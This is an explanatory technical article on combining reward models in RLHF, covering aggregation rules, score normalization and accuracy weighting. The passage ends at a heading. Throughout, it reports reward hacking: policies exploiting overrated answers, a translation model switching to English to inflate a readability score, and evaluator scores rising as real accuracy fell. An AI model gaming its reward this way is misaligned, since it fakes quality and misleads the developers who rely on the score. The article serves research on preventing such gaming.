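# Weighted, dynamic and hierarchical reward-model ensembles

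## Reward models, and why several are combined

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains language models toward qualities that people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a rule. People compare answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The language model in training, called the policy, then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

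Reward models make mistakes, and training pushes a policy toward answers they overrate. Developers therefore often score each answer with several reward models and combine the scores. The group of models is called an ensemble, each model in it is a member, and the function that combines their scores into a single reward is the aggregation rule. In a weighted ensemble, some scores count more than others. In a dynamic ensemble, the weights change during training. In a hierarchical ensemble, some scores take precedence, so that, for example, a good style score counts only if the answer is safe.

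### From comparisons to a score

Training a reward model starts from pairs. A person, or another AI model, sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. The standard recipe, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, takes an existing language model, adds a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjusts the network until the numbers predict the choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ is

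$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each get a probability of 50%. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. For each pair in the data, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer people chose, and training adjusts the network to lower this loss. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by a point and 1.31 if it trails by a point, so pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order change the network most.

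The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 3 from one reward model need not match a 3 from another. Scores from different models therefore need a common scale before they are added.

### What training does with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n, which needs no further training. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger n means more optimization pressure, which researchers express as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For best-of-n, its conventional value is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which grows only logarithmically with n, from 1.8 for 16 answers to 8.4 for 12,500.

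Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The older standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each policy update small. Developers usually pair it with a KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward an amount that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point.

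A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics. The policy writes a group of G answers to one question (64 in that paper), and each answer's reward becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four answers have rewards 1, 2, 2 and 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, and doesn't push the middle two either way. The advantages would be the same if every reward in the group were ten times larger or five points higher. So when the reward is a weighted sum of scores, doubling all the weights changes nothing, and only the ratios between them matter. Doubling the weights doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks either.

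### When a higher score means a worse answer

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, or even while harming it. Overoptimization is a narrower term for the stage at which further training or search against the reward model lowers true quality while still raising the score.

Detecting overoptimization requires a measure of true quality, and asking people for one at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense with a synthetic setup that much later work has copied. They replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million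 to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized answers against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for best-of-n fitted

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. A little algebra puts the peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone, and past it the selected answers are worse than what the policy would have written without any search. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but the basic shape remained.

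Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, re-examined how much additional comparisons help, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Taken at face value, the law implies that 500 times as many comparisons would yield about 40% more gain, provided K is not the limit. It also implies that a developer with few comparisons should stop optimizing early.

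Signs of the same problem had appeared in training on real human preferences. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022) split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against one model and checked it with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training scored the policy higher than the held-back model did. This check is easy to run, but it can miss problems because both models may have the same weakness.

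### Different errors or different qualities

A developer may have either of two reasons for combining reward models, and the right weights depend on which it is.

Suppose that three reward models all estimate the same thing, whether an answer is factually correct. They make different errors, and we combine them to try to get a better estimate. A model that agrees with experts on 90% of test pairs should get more weight than one that agrees on 60%. This is an accuracy weight, and measurement can show that it is wrong. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, includes an ensemble that weights each reward model in proportion to its measured performance. The paper warns that such a simple scheme may make reward hacking worse.

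Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores harmlessness. Each separately scored quality is called a dimension. Someone has to decide how much helpfulness is worth giving up for a little less harm, because testing the models can't determine this. An importance weight expresses that decision.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. A poor measure of the same quality would score near 50%. These models presumably scored lower because the two goals often conflict. A flat refusal, for example, is harmless but useless. If a developer weighted the harmlessness model by its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons, the model would get no weight or even a negative one, and the ensemble would lose a sound measure of harm.

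The opposite mistake, treating a model's accuracy as a measure of its importance, is easier to make. Suppose a style model predicts people's choices 90% of the time and a safety model 70%. Weighting the models in proportion to these figures makes style count for more than safety, although nobody decided that it should. The right response to the safety model's lower accuracy is to improve it or use several safety models.

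Disagreement between reward models also means something different when the models score different qualities. If two models estimate factual accuracy and their scores differ by three points, at least one is wrong, but an answer's scores of 2 for helpfulness and −1 for safety may both be right. A rule that penalises the spread between such scores will favour answers that score about the same on every quality, even if they are mediocre on all of them.

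### Mean, minimum and a penalty for disagreement

When ensemble members do estimate the same thing, the usual starting point is one of three simple rules for combining their scores: take the mean, take the minimum, or take the mean minus λ times the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared these rules for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

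Imagine five members that all score factual accuracy. They give answer A the scores 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and −0.7. Answer B, to the same prompt, gets 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The variance is 0.5 for A and 0.004 for B. With λ at 0.5, the rules give:

| Aggregation rule | Formula for k members | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$ | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | $\min_i r_i$ | −0.70 | 0.40 |
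| Mean minus λ × variance | $\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2$ | 0.45 | 0.50 |

A scores higher under the mean. B scores higher under the other two rules, by a wide margin under the minimum and narrowly under the variance rule. Which choice is better depends on why one member gave A such a low score. If that member was the only one to catch an invented fact, using the mean would reward the invention. If the member was wrong, using the minimum would reject a good answer because of one faulty score.

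Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules come from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -b \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} e^{-r_i/b}\right)$$

The number $b$ sets how cautious the formula is. The result approaches the minimum as $b$ shrinks to zero and the mean as $b$ grows without limit. For values of $b$ in between, the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2b)$ is exact if the uncertainty about the reward follows a bell curve, and an approximation otherwise. For answer A with $b = 1$, the full formula gives 0.38 and the variance rule gives 0.45.

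The approximation can go badly wrong. When λ exceeds 2.8, the variance rule scores answer A below −0.7, which is lower than any member's score and therefore lower than any weighted average of the five. The variance estimate is also unreliable with so few members. Hahami and colleagues put its typical relative error at about 71% for an ensemble of five. The penalty helps only to the extent that disagreement between members indicates error. In an early test on summaries, Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found a rank correlation of at most 0.36 between the two.

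### The first large test

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in the synthetic setup of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and their policy 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five members, trained on identical data and differing only in their random starting values and the order of the training examples. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also ran a version in which they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels.

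In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, every rule for combining reward models beat a single reward model. The abstract reports a gain in gold score of up to 70%, while the detailed results show about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The mean rule showed overoptimization only when the labels were noisy, and the minimum and variance rules showed none.

Overoptimization was harder to eliminate with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules only reduced it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. The cautious rules may have helped by keeping the policy away from answers that some members overrated. With noisy labels and the mean score as reward, the variance between members rose about 2.5-fold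 during training, as expected if the policy were drifting toward such answers. Under the variance rule, it rose by about 20%. Ensembles of four or five members did better than ensembles of three, with little sign of further gains beyond four.

These experiments established ensembles as a defence, but the test was easy because labels flipped at random are not biased in any particular direction. Real annotators may share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and every member of the ensemble trained on their choices will then learn it. Later work has found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the average score from four evaluators kept rising while the policy's accuracy on school mathematics fell.

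### One formula for the whole family

Most of the more elaborate schemes are variations on a single expression. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a point $t$ in training,

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k(x,t)\, f_k\big(r_k(x,y)\big)$$

Here $r_k$ is the raw score from reward model k, $f_k$ converts it to a common scale, and $w_k$ is its weight. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the version with fixed weights that sum to one. The plain mean is the special case with equal weights.

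"Weighted" means the $w_k$ differ. They may be accuracy weights, importance weights or products of the two. Suppose two members score helpfulness and two score safety, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The helpfulness members give an answer 0.8 and 0.4. The first is more accurate, so it has an accuracy weight of 0.75 and the second has 0.25, which makes their pooled score 0.70. The safety members give the answer 0.2 and 0.6 and have equal weights, so their pooled score is 0.40. With importance weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, the reward is 0.58.

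"Dynamic" means that the weights depend on $t$. If the developer later swaps the two importance weights, the same answer earns 0.52. It can make sense to change accuracy weights during training, because the policy's answers drift away from those the reward models were trained on, and a member that was reliable at the start may become less so. *DeepSeekMath* makes a similar point about single reward models and retrains them as the policy changes. Importance weights change for different reasons. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, point out that fixed weights can give very different answers the same reward. For example, with equal weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 earn the same total as 0.5 and 0.5. Training then drifts toward whichever dimension is easiest to raise. Their method shifts weight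 during training to dimensions that lag, fluctuate or stall.

"Hierarchical" refers to the structure of the combination. Pooling members within each dimension and then adding up the dimensions has two levels, but it is equivalent to a flat weighted sum, with weights of 0.45, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.20 in the example above. A gate lets one reward count only when another condition is met. Suppose helpfulness earns nothing unless the pooled safety score reaches 0.5, and the developer gives no reward for safety below that line either. The answer that earned 0.58 then earns zero. No fixed set of weights can reproduce this, because the influence of the helpfulness score depends on the safety score of the same answer. The minimum also differs from a flat sum, since it puts all the weight on whichever member scores lowest.

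## Putting scores on a common scale

A helpfulness score and a safety score added with equal weights can have unequal influence on the sum, because one may vary more than the other. Suppose helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 across typical answers, and safety scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. An answer one standard deviation more helpful than average gains 2.0 points in the sum, while one that is equally far above average in safety gains only 0.2. Even if a developer multiplies the safety weight by five, helpfulness still has twice the influence.

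### Stated and effective weights

The weight that acts in training, the effective weight, is roughly the stated weight times the standard deviation of the scores. It is only roughly that, because rewards can rise and fall together. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived a more exact measure for GRPO, the correlation between one reward and the advantage. For large groups of answers, and with any weights already multiplied in, it is

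$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\text{Cov}(R_i,R_j)}{\sigma_i\,\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward i, $\sigma$ is that of the sum, and the covariance of two rewards is their correlation times both standard deviations. If helpfulness and safety are uncorrelated, the formula gives 0.995 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety.

The two rewards often conflict, however, which makes the result worse. If the correlation between them is −0.3, safety's correlation with the combined reward is −0.21, so on average training reinforces the less safe answers even though the developer gave safety a positive weight. In this example, safety's correlation with the combined reward becomes negative when the correlation between the two rewards falls below −0.1, the negative of the ratio of their standard deviations.

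### A fixed scale from a calibration set

The usual remedy is standardization. The developer scores a fixed collection of answers, called a calibration set, with every reward model, and records each model's mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. During training, each raw score becomes

$$z_k = \frac{r_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose the calibration means are 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, with the standard deviations as before. Answer P scores 3.0 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and answer Q scores 2.0 and 0.7. P has the higher raw sum, 3.3 against 2.7. After standardization, P's scores are 1.0 and −1.0, which sum to 0, while Q's are 0.5 and 1.0, which sum to 1.5, so Q ranks higher. The ranking changes because the scores are divided by their standard deviations, since subtracting the means shifts every total equally.

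The choice of calibration answers affects how much weight each objective gets. Standardization treats one standard deviation of helpfulness as equal to one of safety. If nearly every answer in the set is harmless, the safety scores barely vary, and trivial differences in safety will count for a lot. Adding some dangerous answers to the set would make the same differences count for less, although nobody's values had changed.

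Bradley–Terry training leaves a reward model's scores free to shift by a different constant for every prompt, as Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. A standard deviation taken over one answer to each of many prompts therefore mixes these arbitrary shifts with real differences in quality. It is safer to collect several answers to each prompt and measure the spread of scores within each prompt.

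Ichihara and colleagues tried scaling each reward in machine translation with a fixed mean and standard deviation taken from a 2021 dataset. This prevented reward hacking almost as well as recalculating both for every group of answers. But the statistics differed between datasets, which the researchers say makes learning unstable. A fixed scale can also go out of date as the policy's answers change.

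### A common target

Instead of standardizing scores, a developer can convert each one to the probability that the answer is correct. Suppose experts mark as correct 80% of the answers that one accuracy model scores near 3, and 80% of those that another scores near 0.6. Both scores then become 0.8. This method requires labelled answers, but it handles poor models better than standardization does. If a model's scores are unrelated to correctness, they all convert to about the same probability, and the model loses its influence. Standardization would give that model's noise the same spread as the other models' useful scores.

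When dimensions are scored separately, a suitable target for each is the probability that people would prefer the answer to a fixed reference answer on that dimension. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's score and $\sigma$ is now the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The arbitrary shift for each prompt cancels in the subtraction.

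Adding ranks may look like a simpler way out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called GOPO, which replaces each reward with the answer's rank among the answers to the same prompt. The argument is that reward models learn from pairwise comparisons, so only the order of their scores is trustworthy. That goes a little too far, since under the Bradley–Terry model a lead of one point does predict a 73% preference. Ranking is still a reasonable precaution with a single reward. With several, it discards what the developer needs for a trade-off. Consider three answers:

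| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum of ranks (3 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.50 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.95 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

The answers tie on rank, although C is almost as helpful as A and far safer. The ranks alone don't determine which answer should win, because any increasing function of a score preserves its ranking, and stretching the two scores in different ways can put A, B or C first.

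Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed an early answer to the question of which function to use, before multi-reward GRPO became common. They defined a good answer as one that people would prefer to the reference, and asked for a policy whose answers are good on every dimension. When training includes a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by an exponential of its reward. To favour answers in proportion to their chance of being good, the reward must therefore be the logarithm of that chance. If the judgements on different dimensions are independent for a given answer, the chances multiply and their logarithms add:

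$$u(x,y) = \sum_k \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

This log-sigmoid transformation reduces the reward for improving an answer on a dimension where it already does well. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two dimensions, helpfulness and harmlessness, and another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the transformed sums correspond to an 81% chance of being good on both dimensions for the first answer and 45% for the second, so training favours the first by a factor of 1.8. On a single dimension, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises an answer's relative probability tenfold under raw rewards but by only about 1% under transformed ones.

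Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. The sum of transformed scores beat the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores, both in best-of-n selection and in reinforcement learning. When used on a single reward, the transformation also reduced two of the policy's learned tricks: writing everything as a list and telling users to consult a professional.

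Much of the improvement depended on the reference score. Subtracting it without applying the log-sigmoid changed nothing, and applying the log-sigmoid with a reference score of zero for every prompt made results worse. The reference also acts as a weight, since a low reference makes a dimension easy to satisfy and shifts effort to the others. The log-sigmoid is almost linear well below the reference, so it doesn't correct a badly scaled reward model in that range.

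### How GRPO treats a sum

GRPO already divides by a standard deviation, but usually only after the rewards have been summed. Dividing the sum doesn't change the ratio between its parts, so helpfulness would still count ten times as much as safety.

Dividing late also hides how much better one answer scored than another. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two answers to a question. Each answer gets two rewards of either 0 or 1, which could be for a correct result and a correct format.

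| How the answers compare | Total rewards | Advantages: add, then normalize | Advantages: normalize, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on both rewards | 0 and 0, 1 and 1, or 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Each wins on one reward | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Second wins on one, tie on the other | 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Second wins on both | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

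GRPO produces only two patterns of advantages, a tie and a win. An answer that is better in both respects gets no more reinforcement than one that is better in a single respect. Normalizing each reward first produces three patterns, and a double win counts twice as much as a single one. (The standard deviation here is the version that divides by n − 1. The other version gives 1 and 2 in place of 0.71 and 1.41.)

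Some distinctions between answers disappear whether rewards are normalized separately or summed first. Liu and colleagues give a case with three answers that earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, and expect separate normalization to yield non-zero advantages. With equal weights, however, the advantages are all zero, because the two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites and cancel.

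### Normalizing each reward separately

GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, changes how GRPO computes the advantage and keeps the rest of the algorithm. It has three steps:

1. For each reward k, normalize the scores within the group, as GRPO would if k were the only reward. This gives $A_k$.
2. Multiply by the weights and add, which gives $A = \sum_k w_k A_k$.
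3. Subtract the mean of $A$ over the whole batch, meaning all answers to all questions in the update, and divide by its standard deviation.

The last step keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Without it, some of the training runs failed to converge.

MO-GRPO, which came out a few months earlier, consists of the first two steps with every weight equal to one. Ichihara and colleagues proved that with K uncorrelated rewards and large groups, this gives each reward a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, whatever its original scale. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, GRPO gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, and MO-GRPO gives 0.71 for both. Once the spreads are equal, a developer can make one reward count twice as much by giving it twice the weight.

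In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extended the argument to continuous scores, which they used to train models that describe images. When one answer's scores vary and the rest of the group stays fixed, the mean and standard deviation of the totals under GRPO depend on that answer only through its own total, the weighted sum of its scores. Its advantage therefore depends only on that total too, so answers with equal totals get equal advantages. Normalizing each reward by its own mean and standard deviation instead makes the advantage a sum of separate functions, one for each score, and equal totals no longer guarantee equal advantages.

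Suppose, as in an illustration from the paper, that two captions have scores of (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18), and a third has either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.5, 0.5). With equal weights, GRPO gives the third caption an advantage of −0.71 in both cases. Separate normalization gives it 0.01 with (0.9, 0.1) and −0.06 with (0.5, 0.5). This distinguishes the two cases but slightly favors the lopsided scores, so preserving information about a trade-off does not necessarily reward balance.

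The proof also allows ties within a group. For a given group of answers, the standard deviations $\sigma_k$ are fixed, so separate normalization ranks the answers by a weighted sum of their rewards with weights $w_k/\sigma_k$. Two answers with equal sums under these weights still get the same advantage. Separate normalization mainly changes how much each reward counts relative to the others.

### Experimental results

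Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, whose scores varied more. Under GRPO, the readability score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters rose from 0.67 to 0.90, partly because the model answered in English, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Under MO-GRPO, the model ended at 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. A separate AI judge preferred the GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's 36% of the time, and preferred the MO-GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time.

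The same exploit appeared in Chinese, where 69% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 6% for MO-GRPO. When the researchers fixed the reward by heavily penalizing the wrong language, GRPO's win rate against the untrained model rose from 33% to 72%, close to MO-GRPO's 74%. Normalization had therefore helped in this test mostly by protecting against one faulty reward.

Equal influence can also stop learning when rewards conflict. In another test, one reward model tended to favour long answers and a second reward favoured answers close to a reference length. MO-GRPO barely changed a Qwen model's scores, which went from 5.55 to 5.51 on the first and from 0.42 to 0.44 on the second. That is a disappointing result for a training run, though Ichihara and colleagues regard it as the right outcome for two equally important rewards.

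Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model must choose a software function and fill in its inputs. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, accuracy was 29.3% and none of the outputs had the correct format.

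In mathematics, the rewards were for correct results and for staying under 4,000 tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads and writes). On AIME, a set of competition problems, accuracy was as follows, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
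| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO shortened answers more than GRPO did and with less loss of accuracy, but neither method made the models more accurate than they were before training. On easier problem sets the two methods were closer, and GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate. In programming, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO with two rewards. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, and GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

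Results from other groups vary widely, and Ye and colleagues found the largest effect. Their full method, which normalizes each reward separately before adding them, raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score for correct and complete captions from 43.3 to 52.0. Normalizing the sum of the rewards instead lowered the score from 43.3 to 38.0. On a benchmark of head-to-head comparisons, the model scored −12.0 with separate normalization and −71.8 without it.

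Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, found a much smaller difference between GDPO and GRPO. They trained models of four sizes to write code, using seven rewards that already had hand-chosen weights. The two methods' average pass rates were within 0.2 points of each other for the three smaller models. For the largest, GDPO averaged 48.9% and GRPO 47.3%. The paper's own method did better than both at every size without equalizing the rewards, reaching 51.5% for the largest model. It keeps the ordinary weighted sum and changes only the divisor, which it computes from the correlations between the rewards. This changes the strength of each group's update but not the ratio between the rewards.

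*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, records four failed attempts with variants of GDPO. One crashed and another ran out of memory, so not all four are evidence against the method. The paper attributes the plain version's failure to five separately normalized rewards, which diluted the signal for correctness. That fits the theory, because with five uncorrelated and equally weighted rewards, the correlation between correctness and the advantage is only 0.45. The developer has to give correctness a larger weight or, as the authors advise, let the other rewards count only for correct answers.

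### The costs of normalizing within a group

Suppose four answers have safety scores of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89. Normalizing within the group turns these into 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same values that scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 would give. If the gap of 0.01 is noise, training treats it as a clear difference in safety. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training for AI agents, proves that the random error in GRPO's updates has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. Halving the standard deviation of the rewards quadruples this bound, other things being equal.

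The magnification can cancel a weight that the developer deliberately made small. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a large reward for success and a small one for predicting the next observation. When every attempt in a group fails, most of the remaining differences in reward come from the prediction term. Multiplying that term by a coefficient λ also multiplies its standard deviation by λ, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ in the advantage. With each coefficient Wang tried (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), the agents became good at prediction but finished with task success rates of 0% or 1%. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought the agents back to the level of those trained without the prediction reward.

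In the tool-calling test of Liu and colleagues, the same removal had ruined the format. The two findings are compatible because the division strengthens whichever reward varies least, which helps when that reward represents a neglected requirement and hurts when it represents a minor hint. Ordinary GRPO magnifies a small reward only in groups where the other rewards are nearly constant, as in Wang's failed groups, while separate normalization magnifies it in every group where it varies at all.

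A nearly constant reward therefore gets as much influence as an informative one. For example, a group of 16 answers might include 8 that are correct and 15 that have the right format, with the one badly formatted answer among the correct ones. When each reward is normalized separately, a correct result scores 1 and an incorrect one −1, while good format scores 0.26 and bad format −3.87. The correct but badly formatted answer then totals −2.87, and a wrong answer in good format totals −0.74. If the two rewards had been added before normalization, these answers would have tied. If all 16 answers had been in the right format, the format reward would have had no influence.

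*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which GDPO ranks a less correct answer above a more correct one because of a format reward already close to its maximum. Their method reduces the weight of such rewards as training proceeds. Giving rewards equal influence also doesn't prevent an easy one from dominating training. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, while correctness fell.

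Dividing by a fixed standard deviation from a calibration set avoids the magnification, since a gap of 0.01 stays small however similar the other answers are, but the fixed value can go out of date. A compromise is to normalize within the group but set a minimum for the standard deviation, based on the size of the reward model's typical errors. The constant that GRPO software already adds to the divisor doesn't serve this purpose. In Wang's experiments it was one millionth, which is enough to prevent division by zero but far too small to keep noise from being magnified.

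## Weighting members by validation accuracy

Standardizing gives every member about the same influence, which is a poor choice when some members are far more reliable than others. If several reward models score the same quality, such as factual correctness, a developer can test each one on labelled pairs of answers that it never trained on. The model's validation accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Using this accuracy directly as the weight understates the differences between members, because a model that guesses at random is right half the time.

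### The log-odds rule

Each member of an ensemble can be treated as voting for whichever of two answers it scores higher. For example, an ensemble might have three members that make mistakes independently, with accuracies of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.65. The first votes for answer A, and the other two vote for answer B. If A is better, the probability of these votes is 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.35, or 0.0945. If B is better, it is 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.65, or 0.0455. If both answers were equally likely to be better before the vote, A is now about twice as likely as B to be better, so the ensemble should choose A even though most members voted for B.

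The same calculation works for any number of members. A vote from member k multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by $p_k/(1-p_k)$, where $p_k$ is its accuracy. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the ensemble should choose the answer whose supporters have the larger total weight, with

$$w_k = \log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

This rule is right at least as often as any other way of combining the votes, because it picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes. A member with 50% accuracy gets no weight, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight. Nitzan and Paroush published the rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman gave the same theorem in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984) and traced its mathematics to a 1961 engineering thesis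 on making digital systems reliable.

Weighting can make a large difference or none at all:

| Accuracies | Log-odds weights | Best member alone | Simple majority | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.65 | 2.20, 0.85, 0.62 | 90.0% | 85.1% | 90.0% |
| 0.80, 0.70, 0.65 | 1.39, 0.85, 0.62 | 80.0% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 2.20, 2.20, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41 | 90.0% | 87.7% | 92.7% |

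A member with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20, more than the combined 1.47 of the 70% and 65% members, so the weighted vote always follows it. If the best member's accuracy is below about 81%, the other two can outvote it, and every decision is the same as under a simple majority. At 80%, for example, its weight is only 1.39. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* works out when the weighted vote matches a simple majority in groups of any size. The five-member group comes from Shapley and Grofman. Its weighted vote follows the two strong members when they agree and the majority of the three weak ones when the strong members disagree, which is more accurate than either the best member or a simple majority.

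Many different weights lead to the same decisions, so small errors in the weights often do no harm. However, using the accuracies themselves as weights would lower the accuracy of the group with members at 0.90, 0.70 and 0.65 by 4.9 points. The best member's 0.90 is less than the others' combined 1.35, so the group would again decide by simple majority.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, showed that for a large group, the logarithm of the weighted vote's error rate falls in proportion to the sum of $(p_k-\tfrac12)\,w_k$, up to constant factors. A member with 90% accuracy contributes 0.88 to that sum, and one with 60% accuracy contributes 0.04. By this measure, about 22 of the weaker members match one of the stronger.

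The rule uses only which answer each member scores higher and ignores the size of the gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the log-odds that people prefer the higher-scoring one. If members were independent and their gaps were accurate log-odds, the best combination would be the sum of their raw scores. Accuracy weights would be unnecessary, because more accurate members would produce larger gaps. Standardizing the scores removes this difference in spread between members, and accuracy weights partly restore it. Real reward models often produce gaps that are too large or too small, so developers usually estimate the weights from labelled answers.

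### How many labels the weights need

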